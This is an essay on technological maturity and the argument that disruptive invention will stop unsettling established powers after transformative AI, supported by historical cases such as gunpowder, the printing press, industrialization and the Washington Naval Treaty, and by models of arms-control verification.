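# Technological maturity and the end of destabilizing invention after transformative AI

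## The argument that invention keeps the future open only for a time

Technological maturity is the condition of a civilization that has discovered how to do nearly everything technology could ever allow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition in 2013. In the early 2020s, a few researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence used the idea to ask whether any ruler, treaty or set of values could last more or less forever. None has so far, partly because people keep inventing things. A disruptive invention is a new technique, device or method of organization that changes who can defeat, outgrow, persuade or evade whom, so an established power that was safe before it may not be safe afterward.

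The question matters more now because of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most or all of the work of research and the economy, and so change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A government that could staff its army and police with such systems would no longer depend on the loyalty of soldiers. It is somewhat reassuring that inventions have broken past orders, since a later invention may well break whatever order someone sets up after transformative AI. The counterargument is that this reassurance is temporary, because inventions upset orders only while important ones remain to be found, and AI that does research would find them faster.

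### Technological maturity

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes a mature civilization as one whose productivity and power over the natural world are "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". Bostrom adds that this maximum is what a civilization could reach "in the fullness of time" if no catastrophe cut its efforts short. It does not depend on what today's laboratories could achieve in a century or on what anyone would pay for. Because a mature civilization need only be close to the maximum, it might go on making small refinements indefinitely.

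Bostrom's examples suggest how capable a technologically mature civilization could be. It could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run both emulations of human brains and wholly artificial superintelligent minds. It might also have abilities that nobody can yet imagine.

Maturity limits technique but not wealth, so economies could grow and territory could change hands long after the last important invention. Bostrom expects a newly mature civilization to start with one planet and perhaps some of the nearby solar system, and to need billions of years to gather even 1% of the resources it could eventually reach.

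Technological maturity also differs from a halt in research. Bostrom uses "plateauing" for progress that levels off far below maturity, for instance because a stable global regime blocks further technological change. Anyone who broke that regime's ban could still discover new inventions, whereas at maturity there would be none left to discover.

The political argument does not require full technological maturity. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) note in *AGI and Lock-in* that the only technologies that need to run out are those "whose invention could precipitate large power-shifts". A civilization could still be discovering better adhesives and more elegant proofs. The argument requires only an end to the period of disruptive novelty, when new inventions are frequent and large enough to change who holds power. That period could end well before maturity in Bostrom's sense.

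### Lock-in and openness

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event that narrows the long-run possibilities for some important feature of the world. Many different outcomes are plausible before the event, but only a much smaller set has more than a trivial probability afterward. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord instead says that lock-in has occurred when key aspects of a civilization's future are "almost impossible to change".

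The two definitions differ in how they treat a dictator with complete control who could free everyone tomorrow but never will. Ord's test requires a decision about whose abilities count, since change is easy for the dictator and impossible for everyone else. The test is even harder to apply if the dictator has designed a population that dislikes reform, because it is unclear whether those people have the option of reform. Finnveden and colleagues avoid Ord's definition for this reason and consider only how probable the various outcomes are. They admit that their definition puts a ruler who imposes a hasty opinion forever in the same class as a thoughtful society that has deliberated for centuries, is unlikely to change its mind, and would still listen to a new argument.

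The world can keep changing after lock-in in the probabilistic sense. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organization Forethought, gives the example of either the United States or China becoming the world's hegemon after superintelligence arrives. The winner's system of government might later change a great deal, but which country won could still affect everything that followed. An endless cycle of boom and bust would also count as lock-in. MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it has no clear threshold for how much uncertainty must fall, and he prefers "persistent path-dependence".

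Openness is the opposite condition, in which important features of the long-run future could still turn out in many different ways. In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compared the present to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape only until it sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on the book, calls contentious its claim that history shows a dynamic of "early plasticity, later rigidity". The argument about invention does not depend on that claim. It proposes a particular reason why the future would become harder to change, and that reason could be a good one even if no past society had become rigid in this way.

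### The premises

Openness can have several supports at once, and the argument removes them in two stages. It runs as follows.

1. Disruptive inventions have been a major cause of changes in who holds power and which values prevail.
2. The stock of disruptive inventions is finite.
3. Transformative AI would speed up their discovery.
4. When the stock runs out, this cause of change ends.
5. People with enough power could remove the other causes of change too.

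Therefore openness that rests on invention is temporary, and if someone does remove the other causes, so is openness of every kind.

The historical claim (1) is empirical and a matter of degree. If invention was only a small part of why empires fell, the end of invention would make little difference to how long the next one lasts.

The claim of finitude (2) is a physical one about what the laws of nature and the available resources permit, whatever anybody wants. It needs a further premise, because a finite stock of inventions could still go undiscovered. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" would supply one. On this conjecture, a civilization that keeps up its research eventually gains every important capability that is obtainable.

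The claim about AI (3) is an empirical forecast that affects only the timing. If it is wrong, the period of disruptive novelty still ends, but perhaps only after thousands more years, and most people alive today could reasonably leave the matter to later generations.

The step from an exhausted stock of inventions to the end of a cause of change (4) is nearly true by definition. However, the upheaval will outlast the discoveries, because the last important inventions still have to spread and rivals will acquire them at different times and in different amounts. The step also assumes that nobody loses the knowledge. Bostrom considers futures of "recurrent collapse", in which civilization repeatedly falls and rebuilds. In those futures, the same inventions could unseat powers each time.

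The remaining claim, on other causes (5), is mostly about politics. Even if medicine can stop a ruler from ageing, whether that ruler stays in office depends on rivals, subordinates and bargains.

Premises 1 to 4 alone do not imply a permanent order. Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, points out that almost every political institution that once looked robust eventually fell, from the dynasties of ancient Egypt to the Soviet Union. Invasions and succession disputes could end an Egyptian dynasty even though technology changed slowly by modern standards, so a world with no new inventions could be just as turbulent.

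Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that someone *could* remove the other causes, but they also give one general reason to expect that someone will. Suppose that each year there is some fixed chance *p* that the world enters a stable state. The chance that it is still open after *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is. If *p* is a tenth of a percent, an illustrative figure, the world has a 37% chance of still being open after a thousand years and less than a 1% chance after five thousand. Tomasik illustrates the same idea with a golf ball, which may drop into a hole and stay there if it rolls about at random for long enough.

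This reasoning has two weak points. It assumes that stable states are hard to leave, but Tomasik allows that something might push the world out of such a state, or that the world might never enter one. It also assumes that *p* does not fall towards zero over time. Finnveden and colleagues respond to the second worry by arguing that if lock-in ever became permanently very unlikely, at least some minimal stabilization would already have happened. Their answer is sound but limited, because a world stabilized only against tyranny might remain open in most of the ways people care about.

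### How the argument took shape

Bostrom made an early, related argument about safety in his 2013 article. He thought that a civilization that reached maturity in good condition would probably not come to ruin later, partly because it would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. He did not go on to conclude that it would also have fewer undiscovered technologies that could be used to overthrow anyone.

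Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy brought attention to the question of why past rulers failed to make their rule permanent. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) lists six reasons why emperors and dictators could not keep things as they were, though they would have liked to. Much of the discussion concerns "digital people", human-like minds that run as software.

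| Cause of change | How it has upset past orders | What advanced technology might do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing and death | Every ruler dies, and a lot changes in the handover | Digital people need not age or die, and medicine might stop ageing in everyone else |
| Other population change | New generations bring new values and a new balance of power | With no deaths and no room for growth, turnover could stop or become small and controlled |
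| Chaos | Governments can monitor and correct only a little of what goes on | Monitoring improves greatly; whoever controls the server controls a virtual society |
| Natural events | Climates shift and resources run short | Societies could reduce such shocks to very low levels |
| Seeking improvement | Elected governments try to better people's lives instead of preserving what exists | Less remains to improve, so some governments may prefer to fix things as they are |
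| Competition between societies | Outsiders can attack even a perfectly controlled society | No obvious remedy, though one side's lead, a negotiated division of space or easily defended settlements might end it |

Karnofsky's table of causes has no separate row for invention. He treats technology mainly as something that weakens the other causes, and he comes closest to the idea of a finite stock of inventions in an aside that the rate of improvement has to trail off at some point. He presented all this as one of the weaker parts of a larger case and was "far from confident" in it.

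The essay sorts long-run futures into three kinds. In the first, governments might fix whatever features of society they choose. In the second, military competition might continue and fill the galaxy with the most aggressive and productive beings, a predictable outcome even though nobody chose it. In the third, society might stay truly dynamic, perhaps because people deliberately acted to keep it so. This openness would depend on institutions and could survive the end of invention.

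Finnveden and colleagues supplied the missing step a year later, in a report on why governments have been unstable. Besides foreign intervention, ageing and death, and internal rebellion, they briefly discuss technological and social change that favours new values. They describe two ways in which inventions change values. An invention can reward some values over others. Farming, for example, brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and societies probably became more accepting of hierarchy as a result. An invention can also change how people communicate, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism to spread. They argue that because new technologies cause these changes, the changes stop mattering at technological maturity, and could stop mattering sooner if one coalition were already dominant.

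In the same report, technological maturity is one of a demanding set of four conditions that might together let the world's values settle down by default, without much effort to lock them in. The other three are human immortality, a cheap and reliable way to give AI systems any goal, and AI systems that are equally good at acquiring power and resources whatever their final goals, so that no set of values outcompetes the rest.

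MacAskill's essay of August 2025 restated the argument in reply to a common objection in debates about the far future, that the effects of anything people do now, except human extinction, will "wash out" over time. MacAskill grants that history has been in constant flux, but replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, and the ball still ends up in one slot. The comparison shows that past flux does not guarantee future flux, but not that society will settle as the wheel does. The wheel stops because of friction. The argument holds that society would settle because the stock of inventions is finite and other causes of change would be removed. *Beyond Existential Risk*, another Forethought paper, makes a similar reply to the objection.

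MacAskill adds that technological change would slow before maturity, as researchers explore more of the space of possible innovations, and that the disruption it causes would slow too. The future would then become less open gradually, and the world could be fairly settled some way before it reached maturity. This assumes that late inventions are no more disruptive than early ones. A single decisive weapon discovered late would be enough to reverse the decline in disruption.

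The slowdown would come after a surge in invention. MacAskill expects AI to lead society to develop many of the relevant technologies within years or decades. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in AI capabilities caused by AI improving AI.

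### The opposing view

Finnveden and colleagues describe the extreme alternative to their own position, in which no one can ever predict what intelligent beings will choose to do over the following thousand years. They think it is unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson, the best-known opponent of the lock-in argument, holds a more moderate view. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he expects decentralized competition to keep producing change and doubts that any single power will take over and freeze its values in place. In a more recent interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he again argues that competition is not about to disappear. Tomasik also expects long and radical change, with future values as remote from ours as ours are from those of mammals 50 million years ago, though he allows that values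 may eventually become fixed.

Both dispute the premise that someone could remove the causes of change other than invention, above all competition. Neither argument depends on an endless supply of inventions. Hanson even grants that competition may lead values to converge in the long run.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, much as farming displaced hunting and gathering although early farmers were worse fed and more diseased. At present, technology changes too quickly for any one set of institutions and practices to win out completely, because what works best at one level of technology stops working at the next. If technological change slowed or stopped, selection would have time to act, and the practices it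 favoured might stay dominant indefinitely. If competition continued after invention ended, it would keep the world changing for a while but could eventually close off the future without any ruler intending it.

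## How inventions have unseated established powers

Inventions can disrupt an established order in at least four ways. New weapons change who wins wars, new media change which ideas spread, new methods of production change who is rich, and new ways of living reward some values over others. Inventions have also defeated treaties and bans, which raises separate problems. The evidence for these four effects is uneven. Economists have measured the printing press's effect on religion with some care, but the claim that farming disrupted an established order rests mostly on plausibility.

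### Gunpowder and the lords

A medieval lord with a good castle could defy a king. High stone walls let a small garrison hold off a much larger army, and besiegers often ran out of food, money or time before the defenders did. A king who wanted to tax the lord's land therefore had to bargain with him. During the fifteenth century, heavy cannon became good enough to break such walls in days or weeks. Cannon were expensive to cast, haul and supply, and most lords could not afford them, but kings could. Once castles no longer protected their owners, kings could collect more tax and use it to buy more cannon. Engineers soon designed low, thick walls that could absorb cannon fire, but few lords could afford them.

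The order of events fits this account, but we can't infer from it how many lordships would have survived without gunpowder. Hoffman (2012) notes in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* that rulers in Europe's major powers often won control of warfare while assembling their states, and provided defence in return for taxes. Better tax collection might have weakened many lords even without the cannon.

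The economic historian Philip Hoffman mainly asks why Europeans dominated gunpowder weapons by the 1700s although the Chinese had invented them. Competition among Europe's states, the usual explanation, is not enough by itself, because eighteenth-century India also had constant war and an active arms market, yet most of the new weapons and tactics there came from Europe. Hoffman therefore models war as a tournament to find out what kind of competition produces better weapons.

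Two rulers decide whether to fight for a prize worth *P*, which might be glory, territory or a trading advantage. A ruler who fights pays a fixed cost *b* to set up an army, a navy and a tax system, and then commits resources *z* at a political cost of *c* per unit. The political cost is high where taxpayers revolt or local elites keep the revenue. Each ruler's chance of winning equals that ruler's share of the total resources, so ruler 1 can expect to gain

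*P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*.

If ruler 1 has the lower political cost, both will fight only when *P* ≥ *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)². With equal costs, the prize must be worth at least four times the fixed cost. If ruler 2's resources cost twice as much to raise, the prize must be worth at least nine times the fixed cost, and ruler 2 wins only a third of the time. When both fight, their total spending is *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), so wars are more expensive when the prize is valuable and political costs are low.

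In Hoffman's model, military innovation is a by-product of military spending. Each unit of military resources buys one draw from a pool of possible improvements, and everyone can copy the best draw before the next round. An old technology has few improvements left. Mounted archery dated from about 800 BC and had stopped improving, whereas gunpowder weapons could still get much better. To improve them, rulers had to fight often, spend heavily, rely mainly on gunpowder and have cheap access to the latest advances.

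Hoffman finds that only western Europe met all these conditions throughout the early modern period. China was at war with foreign enemies 56% of the time between 1500 and 1799, but only 3% of the time excluding wars against nomads, against whom guns were of little use. Japan improved its firearms until the early seventeenth century, when the Tokugawa shoguns took control of a unified country and had nobody left to fight. Indian rulers fought constantly but struggled to raise money. In 1776, the government collected about 180 grams of silver per person in taxes in England, about 61 in France and about 8 in China. The effective firing rate of a French infantryman rose at least sixfold between 1600 and 1750. Europeans had conquered about 35% of the globe by 1800. In the History News Network interview *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman puts the figure at 84% by 1914.

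The model fits these cases well, but there are only about half a dozen. Hoffman also infers political costs partly from how little tax a state collected, which makes it rather easy to find high costs wherever innovation was slow. The Montreal Review's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, a review of his later book, finds the case powerful but his explanation of how Europe's unusual conditions arose less persuasive.

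Hoffman remarks in passing that between 1500 and 1790, no major European monarch lost the throne through defeat in battle, except in civil wars. This may matter more than his model for the question of who loses power. Weapons improved quickly for almost three centuries, and the biggest incumbents survived because they could copy one another. States farther away did worse, though not always because their opponents had better guns. Indian rulers readily bought European weapons and hired European officers. On Hoffman's account, the East India Company beat them because it could raise money more cheaply, from its own financiers and from taxes on the rich Ganges plain, and could then hire away the best officers and their troops.

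### Printing and the Catholic Church

The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005) observes in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* that the authorities could suppress a religious reformer such as Jan Hus in early fifteenth-century Bohemia, but could not stop a wave of reformers a hundred years later. Johannes Gutenberg had invented his movable-type press in Mainz between those dates, around 1450. Together with cheaper paper and ink, the press cut the price of books by about 85%. Estimates of the number of books printed by 1500 range from nearly eight million, according to the economist Jared Rubin, to about 20 million volumes, according to Fourie in *What is an Incunabulum?*.

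The 30 publications Martin Luther wrote between 1517 and 1520 sold more than 300,000 copies. A typical Protestant pamphlet had about eight pages. It was cheap to buy and easy to hide, and people who could read read it aloud to those who could not. Transport was expensive and copyright did not exist, so pamphlets spread mainly through reprinting, and towns with their own press had much better access to them. Priests and scholars who read the pamphlets then preached the new ideas. When a town accepted the Reformation, it generally abolished the clergy's privileges and then confiscated or destroyed the Church's wealth.

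In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2014) tests whether printing presses caused cities to become Protestant. He concludes that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by at least 29 percentage points. The 2012 working version describes the study's design in detail.

Across Europe as a whole, cities with a press were less likely to become Protestant. This simple comparison is misleading because printers settled in big cities and near bishops and universities, where the Church was often strong. Rubin therefore controls for each city's population, political status, trade links, university and bishop, and for its distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli were based. With these controls, a press raised the probability that a city was Protestant by 9.4 percentage points in 1560 and 11.0 points in 1600. The press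 had no clear effect in 1530, which is odd, since one would expect print to matter most at the start.

An unrecorded factor, such as how many people could already read, might have influenced both printing and religion. Rubin therefore uses distance from Mainz as an *instrument*, a variable that affected which cities had presses but should not have affected their religion in any other way. Only a small group of printers, mostly Gutenberg's former apprentices or partners, knew which alloys to use for metal type, so printing spread outward from Mainz in rough circles. Distance from Mainz does not predict whether a city had a bishop, whether it answered directly to the emperor, or how fast it was growing. Using only the differences in printing that this distance accounts for, Rubin estimates an effect of 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600.

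These effects are several times larger than those from the direct comparison. Rubin argues that the Church was one of the biggest early customers for print, so presses tended to go to places that were slow to convert, and the direct comparison therefore hides much of their influence. This is plausible, and it would also explain the odd result for 1530. However, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the results weaken under another standard estimation method, which gives a negative but statistically insignificant effect for 1600.

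The estimates also come only from regions where cities differed in religion, mostly within the Holy Roman Empire. In Spain, Italy, England and Scandinavia, every city in the data had the same religion as its neighbours, whether or not it had a press. Rubin sees other causes of the Reformation besides printing. The Ottoman threat encouraged the pope and emperor to make concessions to the reformers, and he thinks politics and other forces did more than early printing to decide which cities stayed Protestant.

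The Church lost a great deal of power, but much of it went to people who already had some. City councils brought in reforming preachers, and princes often welcomed them because they strengthened rulers against the Church.

### Industry and landed wealth

In 1800 landowners dominated British politics, and land was still the main source of great fortunes. Factories, mines and railways then created fortunes that did not depend on farmland, and filled towns that had little or no representation in Parliament. The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats to Manchester and Birmingham. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had propped up farm rents by keeping out cheap foreign grain. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought in large amounts of American grain, and rents fell. The House of Lords, which landed families had long dominated, lost its veto over most legislation in 1911.

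The power of Britain's landowners declined over about a century, and it is hard to say how much of that decline industry caused. Some landowners grew richer from coal under their estates or building land near growing towns. A Parliament full of landowners voted to repeal the Corn Laws during a famine in Ireland. Researchers have used cities' distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg set up his press, to help isolate the effects of printing. It is difficult to think of a similar measure that would separate the effects of industry from those of popular agitation, famine and the extension of the vote.

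This channel may also be fairly new. Mokyr (2020) argues in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?* that innovation before the Industrial Revolution was too weak to raise very low rates of economic growth much, and that its power to disrupt was equally limited.

Production also affects which states are strong. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, by spreading it quickly through their whole economies, so the country that invents it often isn't the one that gains most. That speed, he argues, depends on how many ordinary engineers a country trains. Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because machine tools and basic chemical processes spread across many of its industries. Japan led in consumer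 electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely in the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. The reviewers find his emphasis on diffusion convincing but question how much it explains. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in retrospect, since nobody can tell beforehand which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and that it leaves out politics. David Kang thinks Japan failed to catch up mainly because it had far fewer people and a complacent political culture. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's total output reached 71% of the American level, and its output per person about 85%. These figures show that Japan was a serious rival, but they don't establish that slow computerization, rather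 than population or politics, held it back. There may be too few power transitions to settle the question.

### Farming and hierarchy

Farming changed which kinds of society could grow, rather than overthrowing any particular ruler. People can carry off a stored harvest, and farmers who abandon their fields may lose a year's food, so anyone strong enough to seize or protect the store can demand a share of it. Farming also feeds more people on the same land, even if each of them eats worse, and large settled groups need some way to resolve disputes and organize defence. Groups with chiefs may have done better at this than groups without, and children who grew up under chiefs may have come to see rank as natural.

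Finnveden and colleagues use farming as an example but give no data for it. The first states appeared several thousand years after the first crops, which suggests a loose connection. Farming may have made steep hierarchies possible without making them likely in any given century.

### Why the lead moves

A society that gains from an invention may not stay ahead for long. Human Progress' *Cardwell's Cage and How to Break Free* quotes the British historian of technology Donald Cardwell, who thought that nations stay very creative only for "an historically short period". Mokyr named this Cardwell's law and proposed a political explanation for it. Every new technique threatens somebody's income or authority, and those people try to get the political system to suppress it.

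Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, simulates this struggle as a random process in which institutions adapt along the way. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy ends up in permanent technological stagnation, in line with Cardwell's Law. The law no longer holds for a group of competing economies, even if it holds for each member separately. Mokyr's historical explanation, in a passage from SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell's Law* (2012), is that a ruler who suppressed a new idea risked seeing a rival adopt it or the inventor emigrate. Large closed empires such as China and the Ottoman state faced less of this pressure.

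A simulation can show what would follow if the losers from innovation resisted in this way, but not that they usually did. Cardwell's generalization is hard to refute because he set no limit on what counts as historically short. Losing the technological lead also does not always mean losing power. Russia had never held the lead, but it imported officers, shipwrights and cannon founders from western Europe and joined the great powers in the eighteenth century.

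### When novelty helps those already on top

Long before Luther, the Church used the printing press for indulgences, papal bulls and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Incumbents often adopt an invention early because they have money and a lot to protect. Whether it then helps them more than their challengers seems to depend largely on cost. Only someone who could already collect taxes could afford a siege train, but a preacher with a few supporters could afford to print a pamphlet.

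Even an expensive weapon can help a small group if others don't have it. Hoffman says in Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) that gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence". Rivals can cancel this advantage by copying the weapon, but copying is often harder than it looks. When Spain wanted the French method of boring cannon from solid castings, the Swiss founder who had perfected it had to bring a whole group of skilled workers with him. Getting such a team to India or China would have been much harder.

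Who controls the suppliers also matters, because one printer is easier to pressure than ten. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015) identifies every printing firm in central Europe from the inscriptions in surviving books and pamphlets. Among more than 190 cities and towns, those with more firms on the eve of the Reformation went on to produce more Protestant works, even after the study adjusted for the amount and content of each city's earlier printing. Towns with many printers may have been more tolerant to begin with, so competition may not explain the whole difference.

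Incumbents can also fall behind for sensible reasons. In the eighteenth century, cavalry made up over 77% of the Ottoman army, compared with under 27% of the French army. Horsemen were the right choice for the raids and frontier skirmishes that made up much of Ottoman fighting, but money spent on them did nothing to improve the artillery that the Ottomans needed against Austria and Russia.

### Shifting the odds and changing the contest

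Some inventions shift the odds within an existing contest, as bayonets and flintlocks did by making French infantry better at a kind of war its enemies were already fighting. Others change the contest itself by altering who can take part or what it takes to win. Printing, for example, forced the Church, which had usually been able to deal with dissenting preachers one at a time, to answer arguments circulating in hundreds of towns at once.

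Hoffman's model can illustrate why the difference matters to a dominant power. Suppose a challenger's resources cost nine times as much to raise as the dominant power's. The challenger would fight only if the prize were worth at least 100 times the fixed cost, and would then have a 10% chance of winning. An invention that halved the challenger's costs would lower the required prize to about 30 times the fixed cost and raise the chance of winning to 18%. Most challengers would still choose not to fight. But an invention that made victory depend on something other than total resources would change the formula, and the dominant power's wealth might then give it little advantage.

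Finnveden and colleagues argue that once one coalition is dominant and has as many loyal AI systems as it wants, no technology is likely to favour a powerless faction's values so strongly that the faction could overpower the coalition. This is convincing for inventions that improve a faction's chances in an existing kind of conflict, but less convincing for those that change which strengths decide the conflict. A dominant coalition would presumably be looking for the second kind too, with far more researchers.

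The same invention can belong to both kinds. Cannon changed the contest between kings and lords, but among kings they soon became another expense. On the steppe they changed little until the nineteenth century, because nomads had no cities to besiege and could ride away from slow infantry. An invention is therefore hard to classify before people have used it, and the number of new inventions is a poor guide to how much disruption remains.

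### How much turnover technology explains

Technology probably explains little about which leaders are overthrown and by whom. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, which suggests that other people remove most dictators well before they would die of old age. Changes of ideology may have a different main cause. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom they also cite, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Neither account gives invention an obvious role, and dynasties also fell regularly in eras when technology hardly changed.

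Invention is a more plausible explanation for the disappearance of whole kinds of power than for the fall of individual rulers. Presidents and generals still overthrow one another, but no lord in Europe now defies a government from behind castle walls. Technology's share in such changes is hard to measure because inventions and politics worked together. The printing press had its large effect in the Holy Roman Empire, where self-governing cities and rival princes divided power and a banned author could usually find a printer somewhere. People also remember the inventions that came before upheavals, so a fair test would need to include the many that caused none.

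In nearly all of the clearer cases, there were outsiders who were free to use the invention, and Japan shows what can happen without them. Hoffman writes that the shoguns disarmed the population but kept their own guns and required the lords to have them too, and that innovation in firearms stopped because the wars had stopped. This corrects a well-known story, repeated by Finnveden and colleagues, that isolated Japan almost completely suppressed guns. The Tokugawa ruled for more than two and a half centuries, and the pressure to rearm came from an American fleet that arrived in 1853. A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign fleets to fear, so new inventions might stop threatening it long before they ran out.

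## How inventions defeat enforcement

Enforcing a law, treaty or ban requires monitoring, penalties and force. The people who design the enforcement decide what to forbid, where to look and whom to watch, based on the technology they know. A later invention can make any of these decisions ineffective without any change to the text of the rule.

### Ways around a rule

Sometimes an invention provides a new way to achieve a forbidden result. A government that wants to stop heroin can look for poppy fields, which are large and visible from the air. But chemists can make fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, in small laboratories without poppies, so destroying every poppy field in the world would no longer end the opioid trade.

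An invention can also take a form that the rule does not cover. Drug laws traditionally list particular molecules, and a chemist who slightly alters a listed molecule may get a legal drug with much the same effect. Broader wording is harder to evade, but it tends to ban things that lawmakers want to allow. When Britain responded to new drugs in 2016 by banning the supply of almost anything psychoactive, Parliament had to exempt alcohol, nicotine and caffeine.

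Some inventions make violations easier to hide, even though the rule still covers them. The first large uranium enrichment plants were enormous buildings that used as much electricity as a city. Gas centrifuges do the same work with a small fraction of the power, and Iran built a centrifuge plant inside a mountain.

A fall in cost causes a different problem by increasing the number of people an enforcer has to watch. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that as understanding deepens, individuals and small groups gain more power to do harm as well as good. Suppose that only five governments can afford a banned weapon, and each has a 1% chance per year of secretly building it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% a year. If the cost then falls so far that 5,000 groups can afford it, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of building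 it, the overall chance rises above 99% a year. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an enforcer may need to become far more reliable as a technology gets cheaper.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers.

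| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the five governments agreed to build almost none for ten years. Other warships, such as cruisers, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit how many a navy could have.

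The competition moved to cruisers. Within a few years all five navies were building them at or near the maximum size, and designers used welding, lighter materials and better engines to fit more fighting power into the same tonnage. The treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a smaller one, the *Ryūjō*, that would not count against its carrier allowance.

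Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed both gaps. It counted carriers of every size and capped the cruisers of the three largest navies, with separate limits for heavy cruisers and for light ones with guns up to 6.1 inches. Japan then designed a class of light cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, on mountings that it could later replace with 8-inch ones. The United States answered with light cruisers that also carried fifteen guns.

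Aircraft eventually mattered more. The 1922 treaty limited the size of carriers but not the capabilities of their planes, which at the time were slow and carried little. In December 1941, Japanese aircraft sank two British capital ships at sea in a single day. By then, a treaty that counted battleships would have been worth much less, even if every government had still obeyed it.

However, the treaty had already ended for other reasons. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Many Japanese officers had always resented a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American one. After Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japanese governments became less willing to accept limits set with Western powers. Japan demanded equality, and Britain and the United States refused. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*,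 also attribute the end of the naval treaties to political changes in Japan and Germany. The main naval powers had closed loopholes in 1930, when they all still wanted an agreement, so loopholes alone probably would not have destroyed the treaty.

Technology did contribute indirectly. Powerful cruisers had helped Japan make up for its smaller battle fleet, and the London treaty restricted them. Part of the navy was furious, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the terms. Closing the loophole therefore weakened support for the whole treaty system in Japan, the country most likely to leave it.

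### Why states refuse inspection

The naval treaties had no inspectors. Capital ships took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty thought the number of ships and the size of their guns could be checked without inspectors. The Admiralty was somewhat overconfident. After leaving the treaties, Japan built the battleship *Yamato* behind screens, and American analysts long underestimated its size and guns. But they knew that Japan was building battleships, and a treaty can work despite some uncertainty about details.

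The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. A factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers, so foreign spies could not tell who was complying. Inspectors could have found out, as they had in Germany after the war. Britain objected to inspections because inspectors would also have seen how few weapons it had in stock, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

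The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is rare in general. In their model, one state can arm in secret and another tries to detect it. Let *λ* be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and *τ* the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the deal that the arming state would lose if the deal collapsed, *G* is what it would gain from having the new weapons instead of being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. If we leave out a discount for delay, the state will comply only when

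[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 10%. The deal holds if the other state would detect at least a third of attempts. If an invention doubles *λ* to 20% and nothing else changes, the other state would have to detect at least seven-eighths of them. Inventions can also make cheating require fewer resources, bring greater rewards or become easier to hide, and each change makes the condition harder to meet.

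More intrusive inspection raises *τ*, but it may also reveal where a state is weak. If it reveals too much, the inspecting state may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping to the deal. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating without making the inspected state easy to attack, and sometimes no level of monitoring can do both. In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

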